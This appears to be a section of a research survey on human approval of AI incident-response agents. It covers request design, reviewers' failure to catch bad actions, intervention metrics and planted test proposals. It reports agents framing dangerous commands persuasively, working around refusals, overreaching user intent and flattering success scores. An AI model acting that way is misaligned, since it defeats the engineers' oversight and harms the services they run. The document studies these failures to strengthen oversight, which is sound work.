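Experience with CoreSec, which uses fixed rules to diagnose network faults at Azure, gives some support for caution. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) explains that CoreSec does not name a cause when the evidence is missing or contradictory, which stops any automated repair and sends the case to an engineer. Internal reviews attribute a drop of more than 80% in wrongly triggered repairs to these abstentions, though this was not a controlled comparison. Gaikwad and Pandey argue that people are needed to coordinate the response to events that affect a whole datacentre, whatever the diagnosis.

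Caution is practical for CoreSec because it rarely abstains. It has handled some 650 incidents a day and now abstains on 1.5% of them, which would be about ten a day across Azure. At the 36.5% escalation rate of Dai and colleagues, the figure would be nearly 240 a day.

What the adaptive gate learned about busy periods may also be unreliable. Its training labels recorded whether an executed repair failed, but not whether the staff could have coped with another request. The gate could therefore learn to escalate less under load only if repairs failed less often at those times. The simulated operator may have caused this, because it was more likely to escalate uncertain cases when load was high, leaving easier ones to execute. In a real outage, repairs could well fail more often under load. Dai and colleagues report escalation by load but not false remediation by load, so their results don't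 show how many more mistakes the agent made when it asked less.

The two designs respond to different things, and a team can measure both. If the engineers are busy with many small, unrelated alerts, it makes sense to let the agent restart a stateless service without asking. If they are busy because half the region is failing, the agent's record on ordinary days is a poor reason to give it more freedom. Actions that are irreversible or have wide effects should need approval in both situations. The three risk limits partly ensure this because they apply before the adaptive gate, but they can also vary with the circumstances, so a team should keep the most important ones constant.

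Better ordering of requests can also save the person's attention. In Wang and colleagues' model, several agents share one person, and each can keep searching for an answer after asking. Suppose one question is urgent but its agent will probably find the answer, while a second is less urgent but hard to answer without help. With only these two, the person should take the urgent one first. If there is also a third question that only the person can answer, the person should take the second before the first, because the first agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third. A priority score calculated separately for each request would not produce this change in order.

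Letting agents withdraw questions doesn't necessarily reduce the load on the person answering them. In one worked example, it lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, because asking early became more attractive. The model also covers missing information, such as whether someone changed a setting by hand, but an agent can't get permission to delete a database by searching the logs.

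### What the request should contain

An engineer who has just woken up should be able to answer the request without repeating the whole investigation. Jarmak recommends a question that takes one line to answer, along with the options, a recommendation and the reason the system can't decide for itself. The request should also state what stays paused until someone answers and name a person with the authority to decide.

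Take the rollback to version 40 again, which would remove both version 41's endless cache and version 42's security fix. It spans two releases, so the team's policy allows it only with approval. A good request might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Roll payments back from version 42 to version 40? |
| Reason for asking | The rollback spans two releases and removes one security fix |
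| Exact action | Replace six pods, one at a time; dry run passed at 03:12 |
| Evidence | Memory has climbed since version 41; latest reading 03:14 |
| Missing evidence | No traces from checkout since 03:06 |
| Alternatives | Restart two pods for temporary relief, or switch off the cache |
| Success check | Memory stays level for 30 minutes and payments complete on time |
| Undo | Redeploy version 42, which brings the memory fault back |
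| While waiting | The agent keeps investigating but does not change payments |
| Deadline | Page the second engineer at 03:20; expire at 03:30 |

The reason for asking should come from the policy engine and appear before anything the agent has written. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) points out that a model can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command. It also suggests that engineers should be able to refuse a request from a notification on a locked phone, but not approve it. Each request needs its own identifier so that an answer can't apply to a different request.

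The line on missing evidence is easy to leave out. CoreSec's summaries list which data sources were out of date, which components showed partial signs of trouble and when each reading arrived. According to Gaikwad and Pandey, on-call engineers prefer this to a confident wrong answer, which can take them twenty minutes to disprove. The success check is also useful, and Google Cloud's playbooks for agents include one with the command.

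The action must not change between the request and the approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes saving the complete tool call and resuming from the saved copy, so that the engineer approves exactly what will run. The circumstances may still change, so in *Faramesh* (2026) an approval triggers a new policy check instead of running the action directly. If someone has released version 43 in the meantime, the check should fail and the agent should make a new request.

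### If nobody answers

Joshi found that four of the five agent programs whose behaviour was recorded wait indefinitely for an answer. Waiting is reasonable for a coding assistant whose user is away, but during an outage it leaves the service's users with the fault. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives each request a deadline and a safe default that policy sets in advance. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets an organisation choose whether to cancel or hold the action if nobody answers.

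When an action needs approval, silence should not count as approval. The engineer may be asleep or have no signal, and neither has any bearing on whether a rollback is safe. A team could let some actions run unless someone objects within two minutes, but only actions it would let the agent take unattended.

The first deadline can follow on-call practice, where engineers typically have five minutes to acknowledge a page (InfoQ, 2026). If nobody has acknowledged the request by then, the system should page the next person. After acknowledging it, the engineer may need more time to read the evidence and decide.

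The agent can keep working while it waits for a person to answer. *Relic* (2026) lists slowing down and postponing only the irreversible steps as alternatives to stopping completely. In the payment example, the agent could restart two pods, which its policy already allows, to lower latency for a while. Restarting them would erase some evidence, so the agent should save the memory readings and logs first.

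An agent that stops to ask a person after draining a service leaves that service without traffic while it waits, so pausing isn't always the safe default. The agent should ask about the whole plan before starting, or restore the traffic if nobody answers by the deadline.

The system must reject an approval that arrives after the request has expired, because the engineer would be agreeing to a description of the service as it was at 03:14. It should also tell the agent that nobody answered and that the action did not run. Joshi warns that a bare "denied" can lead a model to retry the action or look for a way around the refusal.

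## Do human approvers catch bad actions?

An engineer can approve a harmful action even when the request is clear and has all the evidence attached. In one experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people approved 86% of the dangerous commands that a coding agent appeared to propose.

Several problems can weaken an approval gate. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Another is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. A third is loss of practice. Engineers who rarely repair a service themselves get worse at it, and probably at judging an agent's repair too. These problems need different remedies. For example, sending fewer requests may reduce fatigue, but it doesn't give engineers practice at making repairs.

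### Bainbridge's irony

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can make the human operator's job harder. The argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate the work they understand well enough to specify, which is mostly routine.
2. The operator keeps what is left, which is watching the machine and taking over in the rare cases it can't handle.
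3. Operators used to learn how the process behaves, and keep their skills fresh, by running it every day. Now they mostly watch.
4. When the automation fails, conditions are usually abnormal. The operator then needs more skill than the routine work ever required, but has had less practice.

A more reliable machine leaves its operator less prepared, because the operator gets less practice between failures. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recounts later findings that people also monitor reliable automation less closely and can lose track of the system's state.

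Operations agents fit this pattern well. Google's AI Operator escalates an incident when it can't find the cause, so engineers receive the incidents it has already failed to diagnose. Bainbridge wrote about taking over from a machine, but approving its actions requires much of the same knowledge. For example, an engineer has to suspect that the release is at fault to refuse another restart of the payment service.

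### What reviewers miss

Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a visible defect, which made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which the checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 misses. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. On-call engineers can be falsely reassured in a similar way when an alert clears.

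A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In a small sample, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Overall, participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible one.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tested approval more directly, in an experiment with 1,053 testers. Each tester worked on a coding task, and partway through the session the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, as approval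 fatigue would predict.

Anthropic also ran the commands through the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's Auto Mode, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic published these results while making the classifier the default, so it had a reason to want the classifier to look good. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk. People guarding a production database would probably take more care, although 13.6% is a low rate to improve on.

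Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of production-level severity that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

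Reviewers did better in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), where 80 volunteers each judged 12 proposals from an agent. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent built a file from the raw invoices and asked to send it to the auditor. Nothing in the request itself looked wrong. Volunteers who saw only a brief description of each action caught 45% of the unsafe ones and approved the rest.

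Part of the gap between 45% and 13.6% may come from how often the proposed actions were bad. Half of the proposals in Hossain and colleagues' study were malicious, and judging proposals was the whole task. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones while doing other work. If the agent is reasonably good, production is closer to Anthropic's study in this respect.

Knowing about the risks of coding agents doesn't seem to be enough to make developers review their actions closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share was 70% among developers who knew of security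 or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who knew of none. These figures are self-reported. Heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Almost all of this evidence comes from coding and office tasks. On-call engineers may do better because they know the service, receive fewer requests and are held responsible for outages. But they may do worse at three in the morning, when users are waiting and approving the agent's repair would let them go back to sleep. No published experiment seems to have had on-call engineers review a mixture of good and bad repairs.

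Operations work also gives approvers misleading feedback. If a faulty release drives up the payment service's memory use, a restart brings it down but leaves the release in place. The engineer who approved the restart sees the drop, and the approval looks like a good decision. After ten such approvals, the engineer has learned to trust the agent's restarts.

### What a high approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. In March, Anthropic put the figure at 93%. It is tempting to conclude either that the agent is very good or that nobody is reading, but the rate is compatible with both. Take two imaginary teams whose agents each make 1,000 proposals, and assume that neither team ever refuses a good one:

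| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 30 | 220 |
| Share that the reviewer catches | 100% | 13.6% |
| Proposals refused | 30 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Bad actions that run | 0 | 190 |

To tell the two apart, a team needs to know how many of the proposals were bad, which the approval rate doesn't show. One way to find out is to plant proposals known to be bad (the next section explains how).

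Many users seem to approve requests without considering them carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. So people are willing to refuse an agent when the decision seems worth their attention. Part of this gap must reflect preference, though, because a user can reject a safe plan in favour of another approach.

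Approval habits also change with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupt more often, at about 9% of the agent's work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

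That strategy can work well for code, which a developer can inspect and revert, but it works badly for actions that finish before anyone can react, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. The figures may also overstate how much individuals change, because people who reach 750 sessions probably liked working with agents from the start.

### Twenty on-call engineers and Nissist

The closest thing to evidence from operations is Microsoft's user study of Nissist, the agent that works from written troubleshooting guides (An, Yang and colleagues, *Nissist*, 2024). The researchers asked 20 on-call engineers, some of them new hires, to handle five incidents each, using either Nissist or manual methods for each incident. The plan was for equal numbers of engineers to use each approach on every incident.

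| | Simple incidents | Hard incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved with no human intervention | 77.19% | 52.63% |
| Steps that needed a person | 11.28% | 15.79% |
| Average number of turns | 2.56 | 5.74 |
| Reduction in time to mitigate | 98.93% | 94.85% |

Even the "simple" incidents were too difficult for Microsoft's existing automation. The results suggest that engineers can work with such an agent and that it saves them a lot of searching through guides. The exact figures are harder to trust. With 20 engineers split equally, ten should have used Nissist on each incident, but no whole number of successes out of 10, 20, 30 or 40 gives 77.19%. An and colleagues don't explain how many sessions the percentages cover.

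More importantly, the study didn't test oversight, because nobody gave the engineers wrong proposals to see whether they would object. An engineer who agreed to everything could have produced excellent results. The speed is also slightly concerning. A reduction of 98.93% would turn an hour's work into about 39 seconds, and the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study needed roughly that long to judge a single action with the full evidence in front of them.

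### Should engineers keep repairing things by hand?

If practice matters as much as Bainbridge thought, a team might want its engineers to keep making some repairs themselves. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, who are reliability engineers at Google, disagree. They write that trying to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". They want engineers to become architects who set limits for agents, curate the data used to evaluate agents and govern what agents do.

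The first argument for this view is the volume of repairs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI tools to multiply the number of code changes by four or more, and nobody can stay practised in every repair those changes will require. Reserving routine incidents for practice also keeps users waiting. A well-designed limit works in every incident, at any hour, while a skilled responder can handle only one or two at a time.

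According to InfoQ's summary of the conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes models as superhuman at reading logs and traces but still prone to confuse correlation with cause. Palcuie wants teams to bring AI into on-call work but worries that it could erode human expertise.

The wrong diagnoses in SREGym give some support to the first point. In the payment example, a model that identifies checkout as the cause will propose a repair that sounds reasonable, and only someone who understands how the two services interact is likely to object.

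Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners in Python caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that people need skill in the underlying work to supervise it, and that supervising agents may not teach that skill. But the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so this is weak evidence at best.

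The two sides may disagree less than it seems. Papapanagiotou and colleagues refer to low-level mitigation, such as typing the commands to drain traffic from a location. If engineers forget those commands, little is lost as long as the tools keep working. Losing the ability to diagnose incidents would matter more, because Google still relies on people for those that AI Operator can't explain.

Google's plan also depends on human expertise because it tests its agents against "golden" data, records of past incidents that human experts have verified. To collect these records, the software suggests which repairs the responder made, and the responder accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. A responder who has automation bias, or who doesn't know enough to notice a mistake, could accept a wrong suggestion, and Google would then be grading its agents against a wrong answer.

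A fair test would randomly assign some engineers to keep handling a share of incidents by hand, while others only design limits and evaluations. After about a year, both groups would handle unfamiliar faults without the agent and review a set of proposals that included some bad ones. If the designers did as well as the responders, Google would be right about the skills too. A team could also track whether escalated incidents take longer to resolve over the years, but that trend alone would be misleading. As agents take over more of the easy incidents, the remaining ones get harder, so recovery would slow even if nobody's skills had declined.

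Until someone runs such a test, Google's position looks strong for carrying out repairs and weak for diagnosing faults.

### What might help

The most obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. People who face too many prompts tend to find ways to avoid them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and links 80 of them to users who had let the agent act without asking. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

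Allowing safe requests automatically can also make the rest more worth reading. If 1 in 100 proposals is bad and a policy engine can safely allow 90 of the good ones by rule, 1 in 10 of the remaining requests is bad. Reviewers then find problems regularly, which gives them a reason to keep looking.

The system that sorts actions may let bad ones through unseen. In a March test, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Given the results from its own testers, that advice makes sense only if people review the changes much more carefully than they do when clicking through prompts.

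Better evidence helps reviewers too. Hossain and colleagues gave different groups of 20 volunteers different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
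| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from providing the facts at all. The further gain from organising them could be chance, since the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, approvers accepted 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each of the two fullest displays. The extra 20 seconds or so per decision is a short delay during an outage, at least if there are few decisions to make.

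More information about the agent's reasoning may be less useful. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, with 12 people in each. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Of the three summaries tested, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps. A later design, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before.

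An approval screen should therefore make it easy to check the agent's claims against the live system. Google's alert software already does something similar. Within about two minutes of an alert, it gathers recent changes, related anomalies and similar past incidents, and links each finding to its source.

A team could also show the engineer this evidence before the agent's proposal, and perhaps ask them to name a likely cause first. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they make people think about a problem before seeing the machine's answer. The idea is sensible but has little direct support in operations, since none of the experiments above tested that order.

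A second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, together they would catch about 25%. They would probably catch fewer, because both would read the same prompt and each might rely on the other to read it carefully.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that a person and a classifier work better together, though the person added very little. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it. A second engineer could likewise look at the proposed action and the telemetry before reading the agent's account. That is a lot to ask of someone at night, so a team might reserve it for irreversible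 actions.

None of this replaces lost practice. The usual remedy is a drill without the agent. For example, an operations team could break something in a test cluster every few weeks and have the on-call engineer find the cause unaided. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they already work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

Teams can also get some practice from testing the agent. In a randomised test of automatic restarts, for example, engineers in the comparison group diagnose real faults. But this is mostly practice on common incidents, and the cases that agents hand over are more often unusual. Drills should therefore include faults that the engineers haven't seen before, such as a disk that fails only intermittently, and a few in which the obvious repair makes things worse.

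## How is human intervention measured?

An agent's intervention rate is the share of its cases in which a person approves, corrects, stops or takes over its work. An engineer's ten-second approval counts the same as two hours spent reversing a bad rollback. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for controlling robots, distinguishes five kinds of human authority: approving every action, approving only risky ones, interrupting, taking direct control, and inspecting the work afterwards. Operations teams need to make similar distinctions and state clearly which incidents they are counting.

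### One agent, three success rates

In an invented example, a company has 1,000 incidents in one month of the kinds its agent is meant to handle. The agent attempts 400 of these eligible incidents and leaves the rest to engineers. It finishes 360 without a person, but 18 of those later reopen because the fault returns.

| Success rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy among attempted incidents | 360 ÷ 400 | 90% |
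| Autonomy among eligible incidents | 360 ÷ 1,000 | 36% |
| Lasting autonomous resolution | (360 − 18) ÷ 1,000 | 34.2% |

All three figures are correct. The 90% figure is useful for judging whether the agent can finish what it starts. A manager who wants to know how much work is left for the on-call team needs the 34.2% figure.

Even the lowest figure can overstate the agent's success. If the payment service with the ever-growing cache runs out of memory every night and the agent restarts it each time, the company's records may show 30 incidents in a month, each resolved without a person. A rollback on the first night would have limited this to one incident. The team should therefore group incidents with the same cause before counting them.

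### Six measures of intervention

Suppose the agent in the example proposes one repair in each of the 400 incidents. In 32 of them it asks for approval, and engineers approve 24 proposals unchanged, alter 5 and reject 3. In another 8, an engineer steps in without being asked and stops the agent's repair. An investigation later finds that 10 of the 400 proposed repairs were harmful. Engineers had stopped 4 of these, and the other 6 ran.

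| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Incidents in which the agent hands a decision or the whole incident to a person ÷ incidents attempted | 32 ÷ 400 = 8% |
| Unmodified approval rate | Proposals that a person approves without changes ÷ proposals sent for approval | 24 ÷ 32 = 75% |
| Override rate | Repairs that a person alters, rejects or stops ÷ repairs proposed | 16 ÷ 400 = 4% |
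| Takeover rate | Incidents in which a person takes control uninvited ÷ incidents attempted | 8 ÷ 400 = 2% |
| Unstopped harm rate | Harmful repairs that ran ÷ harmful repairs proposed | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Human minutes per incident | Minutes that people spend on all eligible incidents ÷ eligible incidents | 19,500 ÷ 1,000 = 19.5 |

The rates overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake. The 8 takeovers, for instance, are also among the 16 overrides.

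A low **escalation rate** can mean that the agent is competent or that it acts when it should ask. The rate can also depend on staffing, because the gate designed by Dai and colleagues escalates less when engineers are busy.

The **unmodified approval rate** depends on which proposals reach a person. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that investigates incidents and leaves the repairs to engineers. The system also reviews past incidents and drafts updates to its diagnostic procedures. The people responsible for those procedures accepted 90% of the drafts they saw. But automatic checks had already removed the weaker drafts, so the 90% does not apply to everything the model wrote, as Ghosh and colleagues point out.

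The **override rate** depends heavily on its denominator. In the example, engineers altered or rejected 25% of the proposals they were asked about (8 of 32), but the override rate across all 400 repairs is 4%. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* uses "how often humans override agent decisions" as one test for giving an agent more authority, but doesn't specify which decisions count. If unreviewed repairs count, a team could lower its override rate by reviewing less.

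**Takeover rates** don't show how long each takeover lasts. *AURA* (2026), a study of robots that navigate city streets, simulated 29 scenes with takeovers of different lengths. When people kept control for longer, they took over less often, but their total time in control went up. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) adds two measures, the ratio of human steps to agent steps and the handback rate, which is the share of interventions after which the agent resumes work. In operations, the time an engineer needs to understand the situation well enough to act is also worth measuring, since it can be much longer than the time to acknowledge the page.

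The **unstopped harm rate** matters most for safety and is the hardest to measure. The example gives the number of harmful repairs, but a real team has to find them, including those in incidents that looked resolved. One of the six repairs might have fixed the service it targeted while interrupting another, and none of the three success rates would show this.

**Human minutes** are the best check on whether the agent saves work. In the example, engineers spent 30 minutes on each of the 600 incidents that the agent left alone, 15 on each of the 40 in which a person helped, and 50 on each of the 18 that reopened, for a total of 19,500 minutes. If the 400 attempted incidents were easy ones that engineers used to fix in 5 minutes each, all 1,000 incidents would have taken 20,000 minutes without the agent. An agent with 90% autonomy would then have saved only 2.5% of the work, and there would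 be no net saving if writing its policies and auditing its repairs took more than 500 minutes a month.

Diviner's results show a smaller gap of this kind. In incidents where engineers used it, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter, but estimated human effort before mitigation was only about 15% lower. The comparison is observational, so different kinds of incidents or better staffing could explain some of either difference. Still, time to recovery is a poor substitute for measuring human work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measures both the number of permission prompts and the total time people spend, including the time to write their rules in advance.

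### Flattering the score

An agent's success rate goes up if it attempts only easy incidents. If the agent in the example tried just the 100 easiest and finished 99, its autonomy would rise from 90% to 99% among attempted incidents but fall from 36% to 9.9% among eligible ones. Zhao and colleagues warn about this in their survey, and add that an agent can also look more accurate by passing unresolved work to operators or making excessive queries. They recommend reporting both attempted and eligible cases, how often the agent declined to act, how often people intervened, and what resources the agent used.

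The definition of "eligible" can also inflate the score. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* reports that Azure's network agents resolve over 90% of incidents without a person, but only for "well-understood failure modes". It gives no counts, so the share of all incidents resolved this way could be large or small. A team should settle the list of eligible incidents before the agent runs, based on the services and faults the agent is supposed to cover. If the team removes a category because the agent does badly on it, the score will improve even though the agent hasn't changed.

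Microsoft has described the same count of 35,000 incidents for Azure SRE Agent in two ways, which could imply different levels of human intervention. In March, *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent* (Jain, 2026) said that the agents had "mitigated" them, which could include repairs that an engineer approved. In April, *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) gave the same number as incidents "handled autonomously" over nine months.

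The time savings are also hard to reconcile. Jain reports over 20,000 engineering hours saved every month, while AbdulAziz reports over 50,000 developer hours saved in nine months. Jain's rate would give over 180,000 hours in the same nine months. Both figures could be true if most of the savings came in the last few months. Neither Jain nor AbdulAziz explains how Microsoft estimated the hours, which requires guessing how long each incident would have taken without the agent.

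Azure SRE Agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents by August, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention, according to Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026). The 50% is a maximum, so the claim would be accurate even if one team reached 50% and every other team stayed at 5%. The announcement omits how many incidents reopened and whether any repairs did harm.

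AbdulAziz also reports that the Azure App Service team cut its time to mitigation to 3 minutes, from an average of 40.5 hours when only people handled incidents. The old average presumably includes difficult incidents or ones that waited in a queue, since engineers are unlikely to have spent 40 hours on work that now takes 3 minutes. A fair comparison would need the same kinds of incidents in both groups.

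### An experiment that counts people as failures

*Cognitive Platform Engineering for Autonomous Cloud Operations* (Punniyamoorthy, Saksena and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic repair governed by Open Policy Agent (OPA). The system monitors processor use, latency and pod health with an Isolation Forest, a statistical method that flags measurements unlike the rest. When it finds an anomaly, it sends a request to OPA, which can lead to added capacity, a pod restart or a correction to a setting that has drifted from its declared value. The system does not rely on a language model to choose repairs.

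The researchers compared this system with a conventional setup on Kubernetes, using the same applications and simulated traffic. They ran the pair of setups five times, for 90 minutes each time. At fixed times, they overloaded a processor or evicted a pod, which gave 42 matched pairs of incidents. Monitoring software collected measurements every 30 seconds.

| Measure | Conventional setup | Automatic repair | Improvement |
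|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to recovery | 185.3 s | 126.5 s | 31.7% |
| Resource efficiency (relative) | 1.00 | 1.18 | 18.2% |
| Policy violations per hour | 4.2 | 0.3 | 92.9% |

The 95% confidence interval for the improvement in recovery time runs from 26.4% to 36.9%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Punniyamoorthy and colleagues describe the conventional setup used for comparison as manual triage in one place and as "traditional reactive automation" in another. If it was automation, the experiment provides no evidence about replacing people. If people did the triage, they recovered the service in about three minutes on average, which suggests that they were already at their desks.

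The clock also starts when each setup detects the fault. The two setups detect faults differently, and a slow detector would start the clock late and make recovery look quicker than it was for users. Timing both from fault injection would have avoided this.

Violations fell sharply, but the rates correspond to only about 32 violations in one setup and 2 in the other over 7.5 hours (five 90-minute runs). A system that consults OPA before each repair should also break fewer of OPA's rules almost by design. Fewer violations would be good evidence of safety only if the rules forbade the actions that harm users, and Punniyamoorthy and colleagues do not list the rules.

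Their definition of "policy compliance" is the biggest problem for measuring oversight. It amounts to:

Policy compliance = corrective actions that ran without a person and stayed within OPA's rules ÷ all corrective actions

The definition of compliance counts an approval the same as a violation. Suppose a system makes 100 repairs, all within the rules, and an engineer approves 20 of them first. Its compliance is 80%. If the team switches off the approval gate, compliance rises to 100%, though no repair has become safer. Even if 5 of those 20 repairs then broke a rule, compliance would be 95%, still higher than with the gate on.

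This definition also conflicts with Punniyamoorthy and colleagues' own advice that engineers should approve high-impact repairs. They report violations per hour but no value for policy compliance, so the definition did not distort their results. But a team that set a target for policy compliance under this definition would have a reason to remove its reviewers. Reporting the share of repairs within the rules separately from the share that ran without a person would avoid this problem.

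The injected faults were also simple, each with a known cause and an obvious remedy. Kubernetes normally replaces an evicted pod by itself, and adding capacity is the standard response to an overloaded processor. The experiment is E1 evidence that automation can speed up such repairs, but it doesn't test whether the system would have recognised a fault that needed a person.

### Planting bad proposals

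Measures taken from ordinary logs are weak evidence of whether reviewers would notice a bad repair. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but reviewers wrote fewer comments, so the extra time was probably spent waiting in a queue rather than on more careful review. The study had no direct measure of the code's quality and could not rule out that it had improved.

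One direct way to test whether reviewers approve out of habit is to give them proposals that the team knows are wrong. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a draft scheme for certifying agents at banks. Under their scheme, the error must matter, and the software must block the proposal even if the reviewer approves it. Hsu and colleagues argue that if approval is only a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings suggest.

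For an operations agent, the test could work like this:

1. During a minor incident in the payment service, the software inserts a proposal to restart checkout, which is healthy. It attaches the real telemetry, because false readings could mislead an engineer who is managing a live fault.
2. The enforcement point marks the request so that it cannot run.
3. The engineer approves, changes or rejects it, and gives a reason.
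4. The screen immediately reveals the test and shows the agent's real proposal.

The catch rate is the share of planted proposals that reviewers reject or correct. With it, a team can estimate how many real mistakes got through:

Estimated bad proposals = real bad proposals that reviewers refused ÷ catch rate

The two imaginary teams each refused 30 of 1,000 proposals. If one team catches 100% of bad proposals and the other catches 13.6%, the first received an estimated 30 bad proposals and the second about 220.

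The estimate assumes that planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones. An obvious mistake, such as a proposal to delete the database, would make reviewers look better than they are, so the agent's own past mistakes are a better source. The samples will also be small. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted proposals, the true catch rate could be from about 51% to 91%, so a team may need to combine several months of results.

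Reviewers who reject everything would have a perfect catch rate, so the team also needs to know how often they refuse good repairs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* handles the same problem by reporting both the share of overreaching actions blocked and the share of necessary actions completed. The engineer's reason for rejecting a repair matters too, since someone who rejects a planted restart because the service is busy has not noticed that the restart targets the wrong service. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), in which researchers looked for 36 errors inserted into a paper written by an AI agent, similarly needed written criteria for deciding whether a reviewer's comment matched one of the errors.

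Engineers should know that such tests happen, but not when. This may make them more alert, which is not a drawback if the tests continue. Planting test proposals during a serious outage would be irresponsible, so the results mostly describe reviewers in calmer conditions. Drills on a test system can measure how reviewers perform in a simulated outage.

### Later audits and independent choices

Planted proposals only test the reviewer. To find actual harm, a team can audit a random sample of past repairs after about a week, when a slow fault has had time to return. The sample should include repairs that ran without approval, since no person has looked at them. Yu and colleagues also suggest a second look whenever a reviewer has approved many proposals in a row.

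An auditor who knows that a rollback failed may judge the approval careless even if the evidence at the time supported it. To reduce this bias, the auditor can first judge the proposal using only what the approver could see, and then look at the outcome. The rest of the procedure can follow Diviner's evaluation, in which a language model scores each saved investigation against the cause that responders later established. To check the model, two experts scored a sample without seeing its scores, and settled their disagreements before comparing their scores with the model's. Cases with too little evidence count as neither successes nor failures, so a team should report how many there are.

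If an audit of 100 randomly chosen repairs finds no harmful ones, the true rate of harmful repairs could still be about 3%.

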